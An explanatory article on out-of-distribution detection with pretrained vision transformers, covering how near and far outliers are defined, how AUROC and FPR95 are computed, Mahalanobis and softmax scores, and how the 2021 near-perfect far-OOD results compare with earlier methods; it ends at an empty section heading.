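# Far-out-of-distribution detection with large pretrained vision transformers: what near-perfect scores show

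## What is a far outlier, and how is its detection scored?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a model was trained on. An ordinary image classifier assigns every image to a class on a fixed list, even when the image shows something that isn't on the list. A detector adds a score for how closely the image resembles the training data. The operator picks a threshold and either sends images that score below it to a person or discards them. This is useful in practice because a classifier of medical scans, for example, will eventually receive an image from a broken sensor or one that shows a disease outside its training set. From 2021 onward, researchers reported near-perfect scores on the version of the task in which the outlier images look nothing like the training classes. Their detectors used vision transformers, a type of neural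 network, that had first been trained on a very large collection of general images. How much those scores mean depends on which images are treated as outliers and how errors are counted.

### Near and far

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) introduces the problem with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 everyday classes such as beavers, roses and clocks. A new photograph of a beaver is in-distribution (ID) because it belongs to the classes and the kind of data that the classifier learned to recognise. A digit from SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier, because CIFAR-100 has no class for digits. It is a far outlier, or far-OOD, because it also looks nothing like a beaver or a rose.

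CIFAR-10 is a harder test. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and none of them is a CIFAR-100 class. But CIFAR-100 contains buses and pickup trucks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* specifies that "truck" in CIFAR-10 covers only big trucks, which is a subtle difference in an image 32 pixels wide. Outliers that resemble the ID classes in this way are near-OOD.

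An image is an outlier here because of its content. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a classifier with a dog class should label it. Researchers call a change in how images look, without a change in what they show, covariate shift, and they call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025) and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) both treat covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID, but the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as outliers too.

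House numbers differ from CIFAR-100 images in both content and look. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark, defines near-OOD sets as having only a semantic shift, a change in content, and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift, a change in look. A detector can therefore pass a far-OOD test by responding to style alone.

### Who draws the line

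The boundary between near and far outliers is a judgement about similarity, and researchers have moved it. For ImageNet-1k, the standard set of 1,000 image classes, Yang and colleagues labelled only texture images and two sets of digits as far. They also tested on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, but did not label it far. A year later Zhang and colleagues did. They considered a division by meaning ambiguous with 1,000 diverse classes, so they sorted the outlier sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. This is a sensible way to separate easy sets from hard ones, but it means that a high far-OOD score is partly a result of how the sets were chosen. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* even includes "very easy to detect" in its definition of far samples. The problem is smaller for the CIFAR sets, because Zhang and colleagues group those outliers by content, with digits,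 textures and scenes as far and other sets of objects as near.

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the choice of a test outlier set a "subjective design choice" and propose to measure the similarity instead. Their confusion log probability (CLP) starts from a classifier that, unlike a real detector, has the outliers in its training data. They merged CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, the scene collection Places365 and images of random noise into one set of 486 classes. On this they trained five convolutional networks, and they averaged the five outputs. For each held-out outlier image they added up the probability that fell on the ID classes, then took the mean over the images and its logarithm:

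$$\mathrm{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{out}}}\ \sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

Here $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of outlier images, $C_{\text{in}}$ is the set of ID classes, and $c_k(x)$ is the average probability that the networks give to class $k$ for image $x$. If the networks give the ID classes a total probability of 1%, the CLP is log 0.01, or about −4.6. Values near zero indicate near-OOD, and strongly negative values indicate far-OOD.

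With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, random noise scores −15.7. The ten SVHN digit classes individually score between −12.3 and −7.6, and the CIFAR-100 classes between −7.4 and −0.8. For the nearest CIFAR-100 class, about 45% of the probability therefore falls on CIFAR-10 classes, compared with about 0.05% for the nearest digit. A whole dataset is rarely all near or all far. Within CIFAR-100, leopards are close to the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, but oranges and apples are so unlike anything in CIFAR-10 that a cluster analysis put them closer to the SVHN house numbers.

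Fort and colleagues cite the CLP work for the claim that Places365 is a harder test for CIFAR models than SVHN or Textures, a set of surface patterns. The measurements only partly support this. Against CIFAR-10, Places365 classes have CLPs from −13.1 to −4.0, so the nearest ones are much nearer than any SVHN digit. Against CIFAR-100, the nearest Places365 class is at −4.4 and the nearest digit is at −6.4, which is unsurprising because CIFAR-100 has classes for bridges, forests, mountains and the sea. But Winkens and colleagues found that, averaged over each whole set, their networks put a probability of about 0.0003 on CIFAR-10 classes for SVHN images and about 0.0001 for Places365 images, so SVHN is nearer to CIFAR-10 on average. Textures was not among the five sets measured, so it has no CLP.

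Places365 did prove harder to detect than SVHN. Winkens and colleagues' detector ranked CIFAR-10 images above SVHN digits in 99.5% of pairs, and above Places365 scenes in 95.3%. The average CLP therefore puts these two sets in the wrong order. The likely reason, according to Winkens and colleagues, is that the networks separate the far sets almost without error, so the ranking among those sets depends on differences between tiny probabilities, which are only as reliable as the networks' calibration.

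A newer approach is to measure the distance between datasets in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses this distance and also describes how it can mislead. Images that CLIP places far from the ID data may share a texture, colour or background with an ID class. A classifier that relies on that cue can be confident about these images, so for that classifier they are near. None of these measures is definitive, so it is safest to read "far-OOD" as the name of particular pairs of datasets.

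### The models and the data

Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before applying it to the task of interest. Fort and colleagues use networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled image dataset with about 21,000 classes. The network learns features that help distinguish thousands of kinds of things, and most of those features are also useful for other images.

Fine-tuning continues the training on the smaller ID dataset. Fort and colleagues took published pretrained networks and adjusted all the weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Their basic experiments used no outlier images at this stage. However, a pretraining collection as broad as ImageNet-21k can contain the same kinds of things as a test set of outliers.

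A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch's vector with information from the others, weighted by their relevance. A patch in one corner can influence a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and covers larger regions gradually in later layers.

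Most of the evidence comes from eight datasets. The CIFAR figures below come from Krizhevsky, the SVHN figures from the dataset catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and the test-set sizes for Textures, Places365 and iNaturalist from OpenOOD.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes of animals and vehicles | ID; near-OOD for CIFAR-100 |
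| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, 100 everyday classes | ID; near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | Over 600,000 house-number digits, 32 × 32 pixels; 26,032 in the test set | Far-OOD for CIFAR |
| Textures | 5,640 images of surfaces and patterns | Far-OOD for CIFAR and ImageNet-1k |
| Places365 | Scenes in 365 categories; about 36,500 test images | Far-OOD for CIFAR, with some near classes |
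| ImageNet-1k | About 1.2 million training images, 1,000 classes | ID |
| ImageNet-21k | Labelled images in about 21,000 classes | Pretraining |
| iNaturalist | Photographs of plants and animals; 10,000 in the usual test selection | Far-OOD for ImageNet-1k in recent work |

### Counting the errors

Every detector considered here gives each image a single score, which is higher for images that look more ID. The most common measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier.

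Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.2. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ID image and one outlier, all except the pair with scores of 0.6 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 83%. Random scoring would give about 50%, and 100% means that every ID image outscores every outlier. For a human comparison, Fort and colleagues reached about 96% when they sorted CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images by eye, which is a near-OOD task.

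AUROC needs no threshold and does not change with the proportion of outliers in the test, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. But someone running a detector must choose a threshold, and AUROC does not show how many false alarms to expect at that threshold with a given proportion of outliers. Researchers therefore report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. They set the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly, then report the error rate on the other group.

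Papers disagree about whether outliers or ID images are the positives. Fort and colleagues treat outliers as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. Most ImageNet papers, including *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024), treat ID images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. OpenOOD treated ID images as the positives in its 2022 version and outliers as the positives in its 2023 version. Winkens and colleagues describe FPR95 as the probability that an outlier is "correctly identified", although lower values are better in their results.

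The choice of convention changes the FPR95 for the five scores above. With so few images, "95%" has to mean all of them. To catch both outliers, the threshold must be above 0.7, and the detector then flags one of the three ID images, giving an FPR95 of 33%. To let all three ID images pass, the threshold must be below 0.6, and the detector then accepts one of the two outliers, giving an FPR95 of 50%. The two values differ by 17 points, even though the scores and the AUROC are the same. FPR95 values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

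FPR95 can also look much worse than AUROC for the same detector. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and SVHN digits as the outliers, one of Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformers had an AUROC of 97.8%, but the threshold that caught 95% of the digits also flagged 8.4% of the CIFAR-100 test images. If only one image in a thousand were an outlier, that threshold would produce more than 80 false alarms for each outlier caught.

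### Three readings of a near-perfect score

An AUROC of 99% on a far-OOD test may reflect real detection ability, overlap between the pretraining data and the outliers, or a weak test. More than one of these explanations can apply, but they lead to different predictions.

If the ability is real, pretraining and fine-tuning have produced a network that represents almost any kind of foreign image away from the training classes. Detection scores should then stay high for outliers unlike anything in the pretraining data, such as medical scans, and for outliers that share the style of the ID images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that a classifier can supply such an ability in general. They argue that a network trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane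 happens to have a feature that separates the two, and that larger models and datasets do not remove this mismatch between separating classes and detecting outliers. In their view, even an excellent score shows only that these particular outliers produced unusual features or uncertain labels.

If the pretraining data overlaps with the test outliers, they are outliers only relative to the final list of classes. A network pretrained on 21,000 classes may have already seen the outliers' classes, or similar ones, and learned to separate them from animals and vehicles. In that case, detection scores should drop for outliers whose kind is missing from the pretraining data. They should also drop for the original outliers if someone pretrains the network again without the overlapping classes.

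If the tests are weak, a detector needs neither ability nor familiarity to do well, because digits differ so much from photographs of animals that almost any reasonable score separates them. Yang and colleagues report the complaint that detectors could do well on early benchmarks by picking up superficial differences between datasets. Fort and colleagues remark that many methods do well on far-OOD tests but do worse on near-OOD ones. If this explanation is right, smaller networks without large-scale pretraining should score almost as high on the same tests, and the near-perfect scores should fall once the outliers match the ID images in source, style and resolution.

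## How does a fine-tuned vision transformer flag an outlier?

The detector that produced the 2021 scores is an ordinary image classifier with a simple statistical step added at the end. Fort and colleagues took a published vision transformer, fine-tuned it on the ID classes with an existing training method, and measured how far the embedding of each new image lay from the embeddings of the training images. They trained on a few known outliers only in separate experiments.

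### From image to embedding

The detector starts from a ViT already pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) built a similar detector in *OODformer* and describe how such a network processes an image. The network cuts the image into patches, flattens each patch into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 vectors. The network then adds a learned position code to each patch's vector and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

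At each layer, attention mixes information from all the patches into the class token, which doesn't represent any single patch. By the last layer, the token summarises the whole image. Its final vector is called the embedding and has 768 numbers in the mid-sized ViT-B/16. A linear layer then turns the embedding into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

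Fort and colleagues left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images, because the model generalised better and produced better embeddings without it. After fine-tuning, they extracted the embeddings of all the training and test images.

### Two scores from one network

The simpler score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. It needs nothing beyond the classifier's normal output:

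$$\mathrm{score}_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p(y=c \mid x), \qquad p(y=c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c)}{\sum_{k} \exp(w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the final layer's weights and bias for class $c$. The absolute value of the probability is a poor guide to confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. But a detector only needs the score to rank real images above outliers. Real digits mostly got even higher probabilities than the noise, so the AUROC was still 90%.

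The other score ignores the final layer and works on the embeddings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it for neural networks. It treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of embeddings with its own mean $\mu_c$, and it gives all the clouds the same shape, described by one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With embeddings written as rows, $N_c$ training images in class $c$ and $N$ in total, the fit is:

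$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}(f(x_i)-\mu_c)$$

A new image then gets the score

$$\mathrm{score}_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

The quantity after the minus sign is half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little around their class mean. Lee and colleagues also combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each input before scoring it. Together, these two techniques raised a convolutional network's AUROC from 93.9% to 99.1% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Fort and colleagues used neither technique.

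One reason to share a covariance matrix across classes is that each class may have too little data for its own. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix estimated from 500 embeddings in 768 dimensions has no inverse. All 50,000 training images together provide enough data. Koner and colleagues do fit a separate covariance matrix for each class, but on CIFAR-100 these matrices need some correction before they can be inverted.

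The last step is to set the threshold, which requires only ID images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual rule of choosing the value that lets about 95% of ID images pass. Fort and colleagues' FPR95 instead uses a threshold that depends on the test outliers. That works for evaluating a detector, but an operator who doesn't know what the outliers will look like can't set a threshold that way.

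### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the embeddings had only two coordinates, horizontal and vertical. The cat embeddings have their mean at (0, 0) and the truck embeddings have theirs at (4, 0). Both classes have a variance of 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically (standard deviations of 1 and 0.1), so both clouds are long and flat.

This setup also determines a classifier. Lee and colleagues show that if the classes really are Gaussians with a shared covariance, the correct class probabilities have exactly the form of a linear layer followed by softmax. The squared term in the embedding is the same for every class and cancels. For equally common cats and trucks, the probability of "cat" at a point $(z_1, z_2)$ is

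$$p(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{4z_1-8}}$$

The vertical coordinate $z_2$ has dropped out, because cats and trucks do not differ in it.

| Embedding | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Half the squared Mahalanobis distance | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a typical cat | 0 | 0 | 99.97% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 50 | 99.97% |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The point (0, 1) is ten standard deviations above the cat mean, so half its squared distance in standard deviations is ½ × 1²/0.01 = 50. No real cat would land there, yet the classifier gives "cat" the same probability as it does at the cat mean. The point (2, 0) is halfway between the two classes, so the classifier gives them equal probability, but it is only two standard deviations from either mean, which isn't unusual.

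If the embeddings followed these Gaussians, the thresholds that let 95% of ID images pass would be about 2.8 for the distance column and about 85% for the probability. The Mahalanobis detector would therefore reject (0, 1) and accept (2, 0), while MSP would do the opposite. This is because MSP measures how strongly the classifier favors one class, while the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the embedding is for its nearest class, including in directions that the classifier ignores. OODformer's detection rule uses both, flagging an image if its distance is too large or its top probability is too low. This rule would catch both points but raise more false alarms than either test alone.

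When Fort and colleagues tested their CIFAR-100 transformer on SVHN, the AUROC of MSP was within a point of that of Mahalanobis distance. Real digits evidently lower the classifier's confidence as well as landing far from the training classes, so not all far outliers are like (0, 1), which MSP should miss.

### Repairs to the distance

The plain Mahalanobis score works badly with some networks, and researchers have proposed several changes to it. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) addresses its weakness on outliers that are similar to the ID data. The paper splits the squared distance into contributions from separate directions, using a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images stood out in the 120 directions of greatest variance but looked like ID images in the rest. There were so many remaining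 directions that their contributions to the sum obscured this difference.

Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(x) = \mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x)$$

$\mathrm{MD}_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$, and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training embeddings, regardless of class. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the two terms are nearly equal and cancel. For that network, the AUROC rose from 75% to 81%. But with a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance was slightly better than the relative one.

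The cancellation can also hide a far outlier, as it does in the cats and trucks example. The single Gaussian for all the data has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 5 and 0.01. Half the squared distance from (0, 1) to it is 50.4, so the relative value is 50 − 50.4, or −0.4. A typical cat at (0, 0) also gets −0.4. The outlier differs from this cat only along the second axis, and the subtraction cancels that difference, so the relative score can't tell them apart.

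Sun and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption itself, since their statistical test on the embeddings rejected a normal distribution for each class. Their alternative, which needs no means or covariance, rescales every embedding to length 1 and measures the distance from the new embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training embeddings. They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The detector has to store the whole training set's embeddings and search them for every new image, though Sun and colleagues report that the search takes milliseconds with modern software.

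Dropping the assumption does not always help with far outliers. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted an average of 29% of outliers across five test sets, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis. But on SVHN alone, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 28%, while Mahalanobis accepted only 9%.

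Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, keep the Gaussians and change the embeddings. They noticed that the Mahalanobis score works very well for some ImageNet classifiers and poorly for others that are just as accurate. In the poor cases, the lengths of the embeddings varied far more, both within and between classes, than a shared Gaussian shape allows. The distance then depended largely on length, so short embeddings got small distances whether or not the image was ID. This explains why the detector accepts plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network only weakly and so produce short embeddings.

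The remedy is to divide each embedding by its own length before fitting the means and covariance, and to do the same to each test embedding:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert_2}$$

For one transformer, SwinV2, the unmodified score failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, and the normalised score failed none. Across 44 ImageNet models, normalisation reduced the average share of outliers accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped in all but three cases. Two of the exceptions were ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation (augreg). Normalisation did not help these two because their embedding lengths were already regular.

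Dividing by the full length is not always best either. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) divides the embedding by its length raised to a power β, so β = 0 leaves the embedding unchanged and β = 1 gives Müller and Hein's version. The best β differed from model to model, and Janiak and colleagues choose it using ID data alone.

These scores are still used. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors on a new, very hard set of outliers. A normalised Mahalanobis score, either plain or relative, had the lowest error for six of eight supervised networks.

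### Why outliers might fall outside the clusters

This arithmetic helps only if the network puts outliers somewhere unusual. Fort and colleagues' evidence that it does is mainly a plot of embeddings from three networks, projected onto two dimensions. The plot shows two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, with automobiles from CIFAR-10 as the outliers. In a small convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100, the groups overlap and the automobiles get low distances. In a ViT that was pretrained but not fine-tuned, the groups are distinct, but the distance doesn't separate the automobiles well. In the fine-tuned ViT, sunflowers and turtles form tight clusters, and the automobiles lie outside them with large distances.

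One proposed explanation is that pretraining makes a classifier less prone to shortcut learning, or relying on superficial cues that happen to separate the training classes. A network that only has to tell sunflowers from turtles could rely on the colour yellow alone, and a yellow car would then be grouped with the sunflowers. A network pretrained on 21,000 classes has had to learn features that distinguish far more classes. Fine-tuning then pulls the images of each in-distribution class into a cluster, and an image with the wrong combination of features fits none of the clusters.

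Some evidence supports this. When Ren and colleagues tested the plain Mahalanobis score with a ViT on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 67% to 94%. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that do not help distinguish the classes. The remaining mistakes on SVHN also make visual sense. The digits that Fort and colleagues' detector found most like CIFAR-100 were wiggly 2s, 5s and 6s, and their nearest in-distribution neighbours were pictures of worms.

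Still, nobody has proved this explanation. The plot shows only two of hundreds of dimensions. Its automobiles appear next to sunflowers and turtles, although the CIFAR-100 classes they most resemble are buses and pickup trucks. It contains no far outliers. The convolutional network differs from the transformers in both architecture and pretraining, so the plot can't show which difference matters. It would also look the same if the network had learned about automobiles during pretraining.

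A more general explanation is neural collapse, a pattern researchers have observed late in classifier training. Each class's embeddings move closer to their mean, and the class means spread out until they are equally far apart. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) suggests that this is why ID embeddings form clusters while outliers stay outside them. *NECO* (2023) also reports that the outliers' average embedding tends towards a right angle with every ID class mean as training continues. But the tightening of ID clusters does not by itself determine where an unfamiliar image's embedding will be.

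Training can even make outliers harder to detect. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied networks trained on a single visual kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. All the training images share the same general look, so features that register it don't help classification, and training suppresses them for ID images and outliers alike. In the example with cats and trucks, such a network would shrink the vertical coordinate of every image, say a hundredfold, moving the outlier from (0, 1) to (0, 0.01). This alone would not change the Mahalanobis distance, because the variance of the training images shrinks too. But Yang and colleagues analyse a version of the score that adds a small constant to every variance to keep the covariance matrix invertible. With a constant of 0.001, the shrinking reduces half the outlier's squared distance from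 about 45 to about 0.05, and the detector accepts the outlier.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the FPR95 of such networks could exceed 50% even for extreme outliers. Pretraining did not prevent this. When they fine-tuned DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a broad range of images, on one kind of image, its embeddings collapsed into fewer and fewer directions and detection errors tended to rise. They make an exception for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose classes come from varied visual settings, so features that capture an image's general look also help with classification. If they are right, Fort and colleagues' detector works partly because its ID classes are varied. Yang and colleagues also list augmentation among the causes of the collapse, which may be why leaving it out improved the embeddings.

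Janiak and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet models is another reason not to credit tight clusters alone. Cluster tightness and the number of directions in which embeddings vary locally together accounted for how well the Mahalanobis score worked, but neither did by itself. Networks whose embeddings vary in few directions need very compact classes, but classes can be looser when there are more directions, because an outlier then has more ways to deviate. The useful directions also differ between networks. For a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and not fine-tuned, most of the signal was in the low-variance directions, the kind that Ren and colleagues had found useless in their convolutional network.

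## How good were the results from 2021 onward, and were they new?

Fort and colleagues built two detectors from a mid-sized ViT with a convolutional network as its first stage, fine-tuning one on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. They tested each detector on the same three sets of outliers and, as a near-OOD test, on images from the other CIFAR set. FPR95 here treats outliers as the positives, so it is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers.

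| ID set | Outliers | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 99.97% | 99.59% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.58% | 98.77% | 1.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 98.51% | 97.14% | 4.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 98.52% | 97.79% | 6.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 99.03% | 96.28% | 4.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 97.80% | 97.15% | 8.42% |
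| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 93.95% | 88.37% | 29.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 96.23% | 92.13% | 18.73% |

The CIFAR-10 detector's results on textures and house numbers can fairly be called near-perfect. That description fits the CIFAR-100 detector less well, and it doesn't fit that detector's results on Places365 at all. The Places365 scenes were supposed to be far-OOD, but they were harder for the CIFAR-100 detector to detect than the near-OOD images of CIFAR-10. The scenes and the near-OOD images were equally hard for the CIFAR-10 detector.

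The table leaves out the FPR95 of MSP because the paper seems to have computed it differently. The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, where a random ranking scores about the same as the share of positives in the test. Places365 images far outnumber the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, so a random ranking should score well above 50% if outliers are the positives. MSP scores 39.6% even though it ranks 88% of the pairs correctly, so the paper must have counted ID images as the positives for this measure. The FPR95 of MSP may follow the same convention.

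The scores were also lower on a bigger classification problem. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet-1k and again used Places365 as the outliers. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 87.4% and MSP 82.8%. The best score, 89.4%, came from using the largest logit. They cite earlier results with a convolutional network of 79% for MSP and 83% for the largest logit, so the transformer was four to six points better but still far from perfect.

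### The near-OOD gain and the human score

Fort and colleagues put most of the far-OOD scores in an appendix. Their main result was for near-OOD detection, where they raised the AUROC from 85% to 96% with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The 85% came from a 2020 hybrid model that trains a classifier together with a second network that estimates how probable each embedding is. Given pairs of one ID image and one outlier, the old detector ranked about 15 in 100 in the wrong order, and the new one about 4. A larger transformer reached 98.0%, and an ensemble of transformers reached 98.1%.

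Winkens and colleagues argue that near outliers are more common in use than far ones, which is a practical reason to care more about this test. A system that looks for diseases in scans will often receive scans of patients with unusual combinations of diseases, but seldom scans from a completely broken sensor.

Fort and colleagues tried the near-OOD task themselves to see how hard it is for people. Their program showed 20 images at a time, drawn at random from the two CIFAR test sets, and they clicked those that seemed to belong to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their AUROC averaged 95.9% over three sessions and 3,780 images.

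This score is close to the transformer's 96.2%, but the two come from opposite directions of the task. The human testers had CIFAR-10 as the ID set, so they needed to remember only ten class names. The transformer scored 98.5% in that direction. Its 96.2% is for the direction with 100 ID classes, for which there is no human score. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the direction used in the human test is easier for people, and they don't claim that 96% is the best a person can do.

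Two other things may have lowered the human score. First, testers could only click an image or leave it, so all the clicked images tie with one another, as do all the unclicked ones. If a tie counts as half a correct ranking, the AUROC is the average of the share of ID images clicked and the share of outliers left unclicked. Testers might have scored higher if they could also have recorded how sure they were. Second, some labels are wrong. The CIFAR-10 test set includes a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer, and a person who correctly leaves these unclicked loses points.

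The human test covered only this near-OOD pair. A person would presumably almost never mistake an SVHN house number for a beaver, so 97.8% on SVHN is probably below human level, even though it is higher than the human score on the near-OOD task.

### Far-OOD detection before 2021

High scores on the house numbers in SVHN were already several years old. In 2018, Lee and colleagues reported 98.4% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, besides their 99.1% on CIFAR-10, using a 34-layer convolutional network trained only on CIFAR images. However, they chose the weight of each layer's distance using a validation set that included SVHN images, so the detector was tuned to house numbers before the test.

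Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector on adversarial images instead of real outliers. These are ID images with small alterations designed to fool the classifier. The AUROC on SVHN fell to 95.5% for CIFAR-10 and 84.4% for CIFAR-100. With a threshold that let 95% of CIFAR-100 images pass, the share of SVHN digits the detector caught fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

Sastry and Oore (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*, got strong results without using outliers at all. They compare an image's activity inside the network with what is normal for the class that the network assigns to it. At each layer $l$, a convolutional network produces a set of channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the image. If $F_l$ is the matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix of order $p$ is

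$$G_l^p = \left(F_l^p\,(F_l^p)^{\top}\right)^{1/p}$$

with the powers and the root taken entry by entry. Each entry measures how strongly two channels respond in the same places. Sastry and Oore use all orders from 1 to 10, and the higher orders give more weight to the strongest responses.

For every class, they record the smallest and largest value of each entry over the training images. An entry $v$ of a new image then adds a penalty if it lies outside the range for the predicted class:

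$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le v \le \max \\ (\min - v)/|\min| & \text{if } v < \min \\ (v - \max)/|\max| & \text{if } v > \max \end{cases}$$

If an entry ranged from 2 to 4 for training images of dogs, and it is 5 for a new image that the model classifies as a dog, the penalty is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. The detector adds up the penalties within each layer, divides each layer's sum by its average for held-out ID images, and adds the results.

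On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this gave 99.5% with the 34-layer network that Lee and colleagues had used. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, it gave 96.0% with that network and 97.3% with DenseNet, another convolutional network.

Fort and colleagues cite Sastry and Oore when they say that several methods could already reach "close to 99%" on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. This slightly overstates the results. The best figure for this pair in Sastry and Oore's comparison is the 98.4% of Lee and colleagues, which depended on tuning with SVHN images. Sastry and Oore's own scores of around 99% for CIFAR-100 are for other outliers, such as scene photographs from the LSUN collection shrunk to CIFAR size. When the outliers were small crops from LSUN photographs instead, their score fell from 99.2% to 92.1%.

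Their detector also shows that a far-OOD score can be a poor guide to near-OOD performance. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it reached 67.9% with the 34-layer network, while plain MSP reached 77.1%. Sastry and Oore acknowledge this weakness and say that nearly all far-OOD detectors of the time shared it.

Winkens and colleagues changed the training instead of the score. They used contrastive training, which taught a wide convolutional network to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations and to keep different images apart. Distinguishing all the training images should require the network to keep features that it could discard if it were trained only to classify. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100% and makes the class clusters tighter.

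With both techniques, a convolutional network trained on 50,000 small images, with no outliers or outside images, reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It reached about 99% with only one of the techniques and 96.7% with neither. The network with both techniques did almost as well as a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is what the weak-test explanation predicts for this pair.

### How much changed in 2021

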